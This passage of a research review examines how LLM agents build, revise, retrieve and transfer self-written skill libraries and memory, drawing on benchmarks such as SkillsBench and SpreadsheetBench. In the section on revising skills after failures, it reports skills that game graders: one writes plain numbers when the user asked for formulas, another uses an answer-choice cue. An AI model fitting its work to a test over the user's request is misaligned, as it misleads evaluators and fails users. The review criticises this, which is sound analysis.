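Gain here is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves with memory, so an agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, gains 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% by keeping its whole history in context and 18.2% by keeping notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its whole history, which cost $18.40 per run. With ACE, the playbook method that did well on AppWorld, it gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run. The researchers conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but their table has exceptions. Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, matched plain history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes than with its whole history.

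*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines why distilling records into lessons can do harm, using a stream of abstract puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of the test puzzles with the raw records of earlier ones, but only 43.2% with lessons that it had rewritten after each puzzle. It scored 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add lessons and couldn't see the old ones while writing new ones. Most of the damage therefore came from repeated rewriting, in which the model merged unrelated cases or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The model also lost some information the first time it summarized the records.

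On more practical tasks, the full set of earlier records was a strong baseline but didn't always beat ACE. On household tasks in ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time with no memory, 79% with ACE and 90% with the full set. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE (74%) than with the full set (66%).

### When the history no longer fits

Plain history has an obvious limit. Suppose each task leaves a record of L tokens and the agent rereads everything before starting the next one. Over n tasks it reads

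L × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of history. If L is 10,000, that is about 50 million tokens for 100 tasks and 5 billion for 1,000. Before the last of those 1,000 tasks, the agent would need to fit nearly 10 million tokens into its context. An agent that loads 5,000 tokens of skills for each task would read 5 million tokens in total. Caching makes rereading cheaper, but it doesn't make the context any larger.

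The experiments that favour plain history mostly stop before this becomes a problem. ContinualSkillBench has 100 tasks in a sequence, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences, with tens of problems each, are shorter than many real deployments. Zhang and colleagues accept that raw records can't be the long-term solution because they grow without limit. They recommend keeping the records as evidence and distilling them selectively, instead of after every task.

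An agent could also keep every transcript and retrieve only the relevant parts. Guan and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.7 on the healthcare tasks. The skill library scored 0.631, slightly below the full history at 0.658 and somewhat above retrieved pieces of transcript at 0.574. The test covered only one model in one domain, and part of the skill library's lead over retrieval came from runs that produced no valid answer. On tasks where both methods produced one, skills led by only 0.635 to 0.617.

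Distillation can also work well when the raw material is long and stable. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about ten software projects. The model scored 5.88 with no help, 8.64 with access to all the source code and 8.68 with only a skill distilled from that code. Using the skill took about a fifth as many tokens as using the source code (52,000 against 273,000). Source code contains far fewer dead ends and contradictions than a record of past attempts, but the result shows that a good summary can keep everything the agent needs.

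Notes may also carry over better when the environment changes. Asawa and colleagues changed it partway through their sequences, for example by renaming the database's tables. Sonnet 4.6 with notes kept the most benefit from earlier experience at the moment of the switch, while plain history helped agents adapt faster afterwards. A long-running agent should probably keep its recent history in full, along with skills from older work and the transcripts behind them.

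### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives every version of the agent the same amount of computation, including what it uses to write and maintain skills. The test should run long enough for a useful library to make up for the computation used to build it, and every version must use the same model and harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that if the model or harness changes, gains from a better planner can be wrongly attributed to a larger library.

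Researchers also have to measure reuse, and counting how often an agent opens a skill isn't enough. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) followed an agent learning to use the image editor GIMP. The agent retrieved a skill in 82.4% of its valid attempts, and 43.3% of retrievals were of skills that came from a different task. That is far more sharing than anyone found in LEGO-Prover. But the paper points out that retrieving a skill doesn't mean following it or benefiting from it. The agent kept revising its skills for adding a transparency channel to an image, yet it succeeded at that task in only 2 of 35 rounds.

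Soft reuse seems to be the normal kind among newer agents. *Harness^2* (2026) compared the files an agent had modified with the library entries available to it. Depending on the benchmark, 22% to 47% of the files contained recognizable lines from the library, but only 2% to 10% took at least half of their lines from an entry. A count of exact copies would have missed most of this reuse. The researchers also reran each task after removing the entry it had produced, so any help from the library had to come from other tasks. This tests transfer well, although the agent could also use entries from later tasks, which wouldn't have existed when the task was first run.

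Finally, one version of the agent should keep its raw history and write no skills. Without that version, a test can't separate the benefit of writing skills from the benefit of remembering past work. None of the experiments above combines all these controls. The LEGO-Prover study matched computation and counted reuse but had no version with plain history, and neither did *SEAR*. ContinualSkillBench had one but didn't match computation.

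## Where the knowledge in a self-written skill comes from

Some skills help a lot and others not at all, and much of the difference depends on where their contents came from. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a skill for decoding old weather station logs before it has opened one. The agent will probably recommend looking for a header, trying both byte orders and checking whether the dates make sense. This is good advice, but the agent would have done all of it without the skill. It would have to work on the files before it could write down that their timestamps count from 1980.

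### What a skill can add

A model's prior is what it would write about a topic unaided, with no document, feedback or trial to draw on. Let t be the topic, s the skill and W some fact about the world, such as the station's byte order. If a model with weights θ writes s from t alone, then

I(s; W | θ, t) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing s reduces our uncertainty about W. In words, anything the skill gets right about W was already in the weights or in the description of the topic. To add information about the world, a skill needs a source outside the model, such as an expert, a document or the result of trying something.

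A skill can also save the result of a long search. Suppose the agent considers two byte orders, ten starting dates and five temperature scales, which make 100 combinations. It already knows every option, but trying the combinations one at a time would take about 50 attempts on average. A file with the answer lets it skip those attempts. Here the log files supplied the missing information by showing which combinations produced nonsense. In mathematics, a search can be worth saving even without any outside facts, because a model may need hours to find a proof that it can check in seconds.

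The argument has a gap, because models don't always use what they know. A reminder might help even if it contains nothing new, and so might writing a plan, because it makes the model spend longer on the task. So we should expect a skill written only from what the model already knows to add little, though it may still add something.

### Skills written before any attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task comes with an automatic test and curated skills, which human experts wrote or checked. Across 18 configurations (combinations of a model and a harness), curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

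In one task, agents had to identify the river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and included code for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The models had very likely seen this distribution in training, since it is the standard method, but they rarely chose it unprompted. Knowledge "outside the prior" can therefore include things a model has seen in training but is unlikely to use unless prompted.

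The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much an ordinary skill helps. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Even so, curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would do.

Three of the agents also wrote their own skills. The table gives their pass rates in percent.

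| Agent | No skill | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with their own skills than with none, but they wrote those skills before attempting the task. In one session, the agent read the instructions, looked at the files as needed and wrote a skill, having been told not to "solve the task directly". It then attempted the task in a fresh session with only that skill to help. The result is mainly evidence about skills written from the model's prior knowledge, and it doesn't show whether agents can learn from experience.

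The result isn't a clean measure of what the model already knew either, because many agents ignored the skills they had written. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs, chosen mostly for their extreme results, and in ten of them the agent never opened or mentioned its skill. The contents of an unread skill can't explain a fall of 11 points, so part of the loss remains unexplained. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes interfered with the task. In one case the agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing its skill but left it in a temporary folder, and the run ended before the agent submitted anything.

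Some skills did contain harmful mistakes. One included, as a "critical gotcha", the claim that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill for that task includes a warning against this assumption, but the maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so it is arguable whether this was a mistake. The clearest success came from an agent that had looked through the faulty app before writing its skill. The skill listed the components to fix and the labels that the test would check. This information went beyond what the model already knew, but it gave the answers to only one task.

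The loss was much smaller in the first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where agents wrote down useful procedures just before solving each task. Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points across five configurations, while curated skills raised it by 16.2 across seven. We would expect a change this close to zero if skills written from a model's prior knowledge are almost no help. The small loss also suggests that much of the larger loss in the later version came from handing the skill to a new session, although the models and some of the tasks had changed too.

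*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for skills that models wrote in a single pass from their own knowledge. On SkillsBench tasks, these skills lowered Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 23.9% but raised GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 32.2%. In the first version of the benchmark, Li and colleagues found that such skills lowered GPT-5.2's score from 30.6% to 25.0%. Because the same model gave opposite results on similar tasks, the prompt and setup probably matter a great deal. Skills written this way may sometimes be useful reminders, but nobody has shown that they help reliably.

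### What rewriting throws away

If an expert's skill contains knowledge that a model lacks, repeated rewriting by the model should gradually remove that knowledge. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models. Each model received an expert's skill and a one-sentence topic, looked for problems in the skill and rewrote it to fix them, without attempting a task or seeing any results. It then rewrote its own version in the same way, for thirty rounds in total. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate had fallen by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth, when all six agents did worse than with the original skill.

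To measure the prior, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic sentence alone. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and had a judge model count how many of the ten skills contained each item. An item that appeared in none of them counted as outside the prior. The method seems sound even with only ten skills. An item that a model includes 10% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being absent from all ten, but when one of the models wrote thirty more skills, the items outside its prior appeared in an average of only 1.1% of them.

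After thirty rounds, 23.1% of the items outside the prior remained, compared with 84.2% of the items that all ten skills had stated. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite dropped or changed about half of the items outside the prior, and only 6% of those had been fully restored by the thirtieth. Using a different model for the rewriting probably wouldn't help much, because the models tend to leave out the same things. About 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with the 48% expected by chance.

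The damage was even greater for text full of arbitrary rules, such as what a particular airline allows, which a model can't infer from general knowledge. In one test, agents serve customers of an airline and a shop by following the company's written policy. After thirty rewrites of the policy, GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9%.

Guo and colleagues then put the lost items back. The table shows average scores, in percent, on SkillsBench, logic questions (LogicBench) and medical calculations (MedCalc-Bench).

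| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Lost items outside the prior restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Other lost items restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring everything recovered 10.2 of the 14.6 points, and restoring only the items outside the prior recovered 8.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that the value of an expert's skill lies largely in what the model wouldn't have written. That is plausible, but judging by their counts, they restored about 1.8 times as many items from outside the prior as from inside it. The outside items therefore recovered twice as many points as the inside ones in total, but only slightly more per item.

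In a fairer test, they also deleted about a quarter of each original skill. Deleting items outside the prior lowered the score by 4.6 points, while deleting the same number of words from the other items raised it by 0.6. This supports their conclusion, but they tested only two models and ran each version once. In repeated runs with one of those models, the same skills' scores had a standard deviation of about four points. The airline and shop policies provide clearer evidence. Restoring the rules outside the prior raised GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate from 18.9% to 37.8%, while restoring the other lost rules raised it only to 19.5%.

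Sorting items this way can also improve a skill without rewriting it. SkillDiff, proposed by Guo and colleagues, tags every item outside the prior and adds an instruction to carry those items into the agent's plan as written. This raised the average pass rate on SkillsBench by 4.8 points, with gains from 1.1 to 12.6 points across the six agents. The tags and instruction add no new knowledge to the skill, so the agents must have made better use of what was already there. Tagging the same number of items at random would show whether the choice of items matters or whether any reminder to follow the skill closely would produce the same gain.

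### Revising a skill after failures

A model has more information to use when it can see the results of its earlier attempts. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had three models revise skills over up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 training tasks. The same model then read the records, including the grader's comments on failures, and proposed up to four edits. A validation gate rejected any version that scored worse than the current one. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times, showing the model only successes in one run, only failures in another, and both in the third.

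Only 55 of the 388 proposed revisions set a new best score on the validation tasks. In 11 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the best version was a revised skill, and nine of those 11 skills also did better on new test tasks. The table gives the change in test score in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | +35.6 | +37.7 | +28.8 |
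| LiveMath (multiple-choice questions on recent papers) | −6.6 | +22.6 | +10.4 |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury bulletins) | +6.8 | original kept | original kept |
| SearchQA (short answers from web snippets) | +2.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned pages) | original kept | +0.5 | not tested |

Of the 11 selected skills, nine came from a mixture of successes and failures, two from failures only, and none from successes alone. This fits the argument about the prior, because a success mostly shows the model doing what it already does, while a failure with the grader's comments can provide information the model lacked. The model can also draw the wrong lesson from successes. After eight correct answers on LiveMath, DeepSeek inferred that it should write out the full text of an option instead of its letter, and its validation score fell from 40.0 to 11.4.

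Successful attempts can also produce useful skills. When Liu and colleagues tested seven more models on SearchQA, the best skills for Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5-Plus came from successful attempts alone. Those skills mainly described the short form of answer that the benchmark expects, which a model can infer from correct answers.

The large gains on SpreadsheetBench came from the simple discovery that when the agents wrote a formula into a cell, the automatic test found no value there. The Python library they used to edit workbooks can write formulas but can't calculate the results. Gemini's first revision included a rule to calculate the answer in Python and write the number into the cell, and its validation score rose from 38.5 to 69.2. Three later revisions, including a workaround for a restriction in the test environment that made imports crash, raised the score to 82.1.

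Much of this knowledge is about the test. Gemini's skill requires plain numbers even when the instructions ask for a formula, which wouldn't suit a user who wants the totals to update. DeepSeek's skill for LiveMath includes the observation that the correct option is often the one stating that a stronger result can be proven, which helps with passing the test but not with doing mathematics. The gains were also narrow. On unseen workbooks, GPT-5.5's revised skill added 53.3 points on tasks that changed individual cells but only 2.9 on tasks that changed whole sheets. Feedback can supply knowledge from outside the model's prior, but whether it is useful elsewhere depends on what the grader rewards.

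GPT-5.5's result on LiveMath shows that revision can do harm. With the selected skill, the model got two more of the 35 validation questions right, so the skill passed the gate, but the model got seven fewer of the 106 test questions right. On DocVQA, GPT-5.5 already scored 96.2 on the validation tasks, and none of its 23 proposed revisions raised that score.

### Whether more attempts would have found the answer

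Liu and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts could match the revised skill. They gave GPT-5.5 the original skill and up to four attempts at each SpreadsheetBench task, counting the task as solved if any attempt passed. This raised the score only from 50.5% to 54.8%, whereas the model scored 85.8% on a single attempt with the revised skill. The two approaches used broadly similar amounts of computation: the run that produced the revised skill took roughly 800 attempts at training and validation tasks, and the repeated attempts added 843 at test tasks. The runs with other kinds of feedback used additional computation.

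If its four attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, the model would have solved about 94% of the tasks. The actual figure was so much lower because the model kept failing on the same ones. Such repeated failures would result from a missing fact rather than bad luck. For example, an agent that doesn't know the test can't read formulas will probably write one on every attempt.

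On other benchmarks, extra attempts did about as well as the revised skill or better. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% on SearchQA with up to six attempts and 77.9% with its revised skill, and on OfficeQA both approaches scored 69.6%. On LiveMath, eight attempts raised the score from 49.1% to 68.9%, while the revised skill lowered it to 42.5%. The model could evidently produce many of the right answers without learning anything new. A skill may still be useful in such cases. The scores for extra attempts count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone asking a question usually can't tell which attempt is correct, and would benefit from a skill that made the right answer come first.

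Repeated attempts therefore roughly show what a skill contributes. If the model can solve a task within a few tries without the skill, the skill mostly shortens the search or reminds the model of something it knows. If the model fails every time without the skill and then succeeds with it, the skill probably contains something the model didn't already know. Guo and colleagues found the second pattern when they gave GPT-5.6-Luna at least 16 attempts at every SkillsBench task. With the experts' original skills, the model solved 14 tasks at least once that it never solved with the rewritten skills. The reverse was true of only two tasks.

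### Looking things up before writing

Documents can give an agent outside knowledge before it attempts a task. Guo and colleagues found a hint of this when GPT-5.6-Luna rewrote the skills for medical calculations. Thirty rewrites lowered performance by 7.0 points without web search and by 4.3 points with it, so searching made up for part of the loss.

In OpenSkill, the agent first searches documentation, code repositories and the web, then writes up to four skills from what it finds. It also collects facts to use as checks, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the format specified in a library's documentation. A separate session of the model turns these facts into tests, and the agent revises its skills up to three times to pass them. The agent never sees the benchmark's own tests or answers.

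On SkillsBench tasks, this raised Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%, close to the 44.5% and 44.8% they scored with human-written skills. The best of the other automatic methods reached 34.7% and 33.3%. Yan and colleagues kept the benchmark's name out of the searches, but Li and colleagues had allowed contributors to take curated skills from public repositories, so the agents may have found some of the same material. The argument about the prior would still hold in that case, since the knowledge would still have come from experts, but the result would be weaker evidence that an agent can work out expertise for itself.

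Some knowledge isn't on the web, and an agent may not find what is there. On manufacturing tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 46.7% with human-written skills and zero with OpenSkill's. OpenSkill also writes new skills for each task using that task's instructions, so its scores show that research helps with the current task, but not whether the skills would be worth keeping for later ones.

Yan and colleagues measured what each part contributed on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skill and 74.5% with skills based only on its own knowledge. Adding research raised the lower score to 80.6%, adding the self-made tests raised it to 80.8%, and adding both raised it to 82.7%. On this benchmark, then, research and testing mainly made up for the drop caused by writing skills from the model's own knowledge alone. This isn't surprising, because a social reasoning puzzle usually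 contains the facts needed to solve it.

The self-made tests were a weak substitute for real feedback. On SkillsBench, they matched the actual results 60.7% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right 51.2% of the time. On SocialMaze, allowing more rounds of revision against the tests lowered the score, from 82.7% with up to three rounds to 78.0% with up to ten, probably because the agent was fitting its skills to its own tests.

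### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies varies only the source of the knowledge. To do that, researchers could have one model write three skills on each topic, using the same length and amount of computation for each. The model would write one skill from the topic alone, another after reasoning through practice tasks without running anything, and a third after attempting those tasks and seeing the results. The harness would place the skill in the agent's context, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on whether the agent chose to read it. The agent would then work on new tasks.

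Let N be the score with no skill, T the score with the skill written from the topic alone, P the score with the skill written after practice on paper, and F the score with the skill written after real attempts. The total gain is then

F − N = (T − N) + (P − T) + (F − P).

The three brackets measure, in order, the value of reminders, extra thought, and feedback from the world. If the argument about the prior is right, F − P should be the largest, except on subjects such as mathematics, where a long search can produce something worth saving without outside facts. If T − N accounted for most of the gain on practical tasks, the argument would be wrong about what makes skills useful.

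Two more skills would help explain the result. The model would write one from documents alone, without attempting any tasks, to compare reading with practice. It would write the other from real attempts whose results the researchers had shuffled between tasks. If the shuffled results helped as much as the real ones, the model would be benefiting from something other than the information in them. This control is worth including because when Jiang and colleagues shuffled skill cards, about two thirds of the gain from training remained. Agents in ContinualSkillBench also gained as much from keeping feedback in plain history as from turning it into skills, which is another reason for caution.

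The experiment would need many more runs than most of these studies used. When Guo and colleagues repeated the whole of SkillsBench with GPT-5.6-Luna, the standard deviation of the score was 3.9 points with the original skills and 4.6 with the rewritten ones. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about √(3.9² + 4.6²) = 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

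(2.8 × 6 / 5)² ≈ 11

complete runs of each version. Li and colleagues used three runs for their main results, and Guo and colleagues ran most versions once.

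## Whether a library keeps its value as it grows and models change

A skill that supplies a fact the model lacks may be useless a year later. By then the agent may have hundreds of other skills to choose from, the software the skill depends on may have changed, or the developer may have switched to a model that doesn't need the skill. Most experiments with skill libraries last hours or days, so much of the evidence on whether skills stay useful is indirect.

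### Finding the right skill

In a small library, the model chooses from the list of names and descriptions in its context. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also influences this choice, because it controls which folders are scanned, how the descriptions are presented and how many fit. A library of thousands of skills needs a search engine to find candidates before the model chooses. Keyword search looks for shared words, while embedding search, which Voyager used, looks for similar meanings. The agent can also run several searches, read the results and reword its query.

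Suppose the right skill raises an agent's success rate by 20 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 8. If the agent picks the right skill with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, the average gain in points is

20p − 8(1 − p) = 28p − 8.

The gain is zero when p is 8/28, so the library helps only if the agent chooses correctly more than about 29% of the time. The library adds 6 points at 50% and 17.2 at 90%.

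The chance of choosing the right skill tends to fall as the library grows. Suppose each irrelevant skill has an independent 0.1% chance of looking like a better match than the right one. With N irrelevant skills, the right one ranks first with probability 0.999ᴺ. That is 90% for 100 skills and 50% for about 700, and it falls to the 29% threshold at about 1,250. Real skills aren't independent, and one skill closely related to the right one can cause more confusion than a thousand on other subjects. This calculation also leaves out the new tasks that a bigger library covers and the agent's option of loading no skill.

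### A search through 34,000 skills

For *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
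| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Opus 4.6 gained 20 points when it had to load every curated skill, and 4.2 points fewer when it could choose which to load. It lost another 7.7 points when the researchers mixed in similar skills from the big collection, even though it then had only five skills to choose from. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs before this change and 31% after it. A few similar skills can evidently reduce the gain a lot, even if the library doesn't grow.

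Searching for skills caused further losses. When Opus 4.6 wrote and revised its own queries, its top five results contained 65.5% of the curated skills on average. A single embedding search based on the task description found 47.0%, and repeated keyword searches found 26.6%.

With the curated skills removed, the gain for Opus 4.6 shrank to 3 points, and the other two models did slightly worse than with no skills. Each figure comes from about 250 runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. The results also reflect the contents of the collection as much as its size. SkillsBench's curated skills fit their tasks closely. For one flood task, they included the data source, the web address for the flood thresholds and the code for counting flood days. An agent that builds a library from its own work would probably find better matches there than among skills written by strangers.

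Agents can recover some of the loss by rewriting the skills they retrieve. In the most successful version, the agent read the retrieved skills, attempted the task, judged its own attempt and wrote new skills that combined the useful parts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills, retrieval alone raised the pass rate of Opus 4.6 from 57.7% to 61.4%, and rewriting raised it to 65.5%. In one task, which involved splitting a neural network across several processors, the agent merged a skill about dividing up the weights with another about custom gradient calculations, and its program passed every test.

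The agent without skills didn't get a practice attempt, so some of the last 4 points may come from extra computation. Rewriting also depends on which skills are available to rewrite. On SkillsBench, rewriting raised Opus 4.6's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but lowered it from 38.4% to 37.9% when it didn't.

### Keeping every skill in view

A developer could avoid searching the library by putting all of it in the context. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten skills for serving customers of a simulated shop. They compared it with their system, Recuris, which keeps a list of what the customer wants and ticks off an item only when a tool's output confirms it. When the agent drafts an action that would change an order, Recuris holds the action back, adds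 the one skill written for that action to the context and lets the agent draft it again.

Recuris completed 83.6% of the tasks. With the same skills always in its prompt, the agent completed 65.6% and used 46% more tokens for each success. The skills added only about 3,100 tokens to the first prompt, so lack of space can't explain the worse results. Yu and colleagues think the agent had nothing to indicate when each skill was relevant. It often discussed a change with the customer and never made it.

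The skills themselves added very little. With the checked list and no skills, the agent completed 82.0% of tasks, so supplying the right skill at the right moment added about 1.5 points, well within the noise. Showing all the skills all the time lowered the completion rate by more than 16 points. The calculation above assumed that a good choice helps more than a bad one hurts, but in this shop bad choices hurt more. But the experiment used only one mid-sized model, and a stronger one might ignore irrelevant instructions more easily.

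### How skills go bad

Even the right skill may have stopped working. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls the accumulated defects of a library "skill technical debt", after the software engineers' term for neglected repairs that cause trouble later. The weather station script could develop several of these defects. New firmware could change the record layout and make the script out of date. A charting skill might start taking temperatures in degrees while the script still produces tenths of a degree. The agent might save near-copies of the script for two other stations and later correct only one of them. If no skill checks that the temperatures are plausible, the agent may not notice these problems.

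SkillOps gives each skill a contract stating what it needs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. It then uses simple rules to find and fix problems. It merges skills with identical code, inserts a converter where one skill's output doesn't suit the next, adds missing checks, and retires rarely useful skills that have a duplicate. A pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and almost no model calls.

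When Song and colleagues cleaned a 200-skill library for seven existing agents, success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points, with the largest gain for an agent that combined keyword and embedding search. They then enlarged the library from 200 skills to 2,000 while raising the share of damaged skills from 15% to 90%. The success rate of an agent using that kind of search fell from 43.4% to 35.9%, but the rate for an agent that had GPT-4o-mini rank the skills fell only from 51.0% to 49.4%. Ranking skills with even a small, old model seems to work better in a messy library than matching text.

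SkillOps's own agent stayed at about 80% throughout, but the comparison is unfair because SkillOps relies in some settings on being given the correct details, such as which object to move, while the other agents had to work them out. The experiment also doesn't show how quickly a working library deteriorates, because only 229 of the skills were real and the researchers made the rest by damaging copies.

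In Recuris, a more natural example, eight accepted updates added 51 skills, revised two and deleted none, which left 17 pairs of near-duplicates. Removing several skills from one version made no measurable difference, so the clutter was apparently harmless at that size. Losing the link between skills and the actions that should have triggered them did more harm. This happened to a later version in one series of updates. The agent used no skill on any of the 86 test tasks, and its success rate was 57.9%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier version.

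### Deciding what to delete

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, judge skills by their results. After each round, a skill's utility u becomes

0.6u + 0.4r̄,

where r̄ is the average score on the tasks that used it. The harness ranks the candidates for a new task by

0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × utility.

A skill with relevance 0.9 and utility 0.2 scores 0.48, so it ranks below one with relevance 0.7 and utility 0.8, which scores 0.76. SELM keeps at most 30 skills, removes those that score badly and blocks their names from returning. A validation gate tests each new version of the library.

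On SpreadsheetBench, Opus 4.6 scored 44.3% with no skills and 56.5% with SELM. Removing SELM's block on deleted skills lowered the score to 50.4%, and removing utility from the ranking lowered it to 49.2%. Removing the gate lowered it to 42.5%, so unchecked growth left the agent slightly worse off than having no library. In a run with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, accuracy on the validation tasks stayed at 17.5% as the library grew from five skills to ten, then rose to 30.0% in the next round, when SELM added two skills and marked down four. This supports the sceptics' point that a library's size is a poor guide to its value, as with the hundreds of narrow skills that GPT-4o wrote in ContinualSkillBench.

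SELM's utility score is flawed because r̄ depends on how hard the tasks are. A skill that raises success on very hard tasks from 5% to 25% gets a utility near 0.25, while a useless skill for easy tasks might get 0.9. Pruning by this score could delete the skills an agent needs most.

### Handing a library to another model

The test in which AutoGPT used Voyager's programs changed the harness but kept the same model, GPT-4. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the model. Its agent, running mainly on Claude Opus 5, explored a traffic simulator for about 80 hours. It began with five skills and, after 54 maintenance passes, finished with 150 skills and 153 pages of notes. Reuse helped expose old bugs. When the agent used its map-downloading script on a new task, it found and fixed a bug that made the script fail for places with negative longitudes.

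Three other models then used the finished library on two sets of 40 tasks. The table shows how many they solved.

| Model | Easier set, plain agent | Easier set, SimSkill | Harder set, plain agent | Harder set, SimSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 23 | 0 | 2 |

The third model, GLM-5.2, solved one fewer task with SimSkill on the easier set and the same number on the harder one. Its median cost on the easier set fell by about 31%, while the other two models cost more.

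Qwen3.7-Max had the biggest gain, 25 points, and the library accounts for seven of its ten extra tasks. The other three came from SimSkill's harness, which includes a critic and raised the model from 13 tasks to 16 with no skills or notes. Adding skills alone brought it to 20, notes alone to 19, and both together to 23.

Several other tests moved skills from a strong model to a weaker one. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on six easy tasks with a real robot from 4 of 30 trials (13.3%) to 21 of 30 (70.0%). In *SkillCommit* (2026), the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 26.3 points from a larger Qwen model's library and 20.8 from GPT-5.4's.

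Such transfers can also lower performance. Yan and colleagues gave four weaker models skills that Opus 4.6 had written using the AutoSkill method, and those models did worse than they did without skills. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 transfers between models, of which 42% raised the score by more than 5 points and 30% lowered it.

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a strong model fills in steps that a skill leaves out, while a weak model skips them. Its method finds where the two models diverge when carrying out the same skill and revises the skill's text at those points. The revised skill also helped the strong model, which fits this explanation, since spelling out a missing step shouldn't hurt either model.

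### Moving up to a stronger model

A developer who upgrades needs skills to transfer in the opposite direction, from an older or weaker model to a better one. In *Work2Skill* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills from records of people's work on a computer, then tried both sets on 64 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 23.4% of the time with no skills, 39.1% with Qwen's and 48.4% with its own. The inherited skills helped, but the stronger model did better with skills it wrote itself from the same kind of material, so developers should keep the original records for a new model to use.

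Yu and colleagues built Recuris's memory by studying the failures of a mid-sized model, Doubao-2.0-Pro, and then gave it unchanged to stronger models. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose about 18 points to 76.1%, and Claude Opus 5's rose nearly 16 points to 87.9%. This is strong evidence that a frontier model can use lessons from a weaker model's mistakes. But the memory includes the task list and its checks as well as skills, and the list accounted for nearly all of the original model's gain, so the skills may have contributed little to the stronger models' gains.

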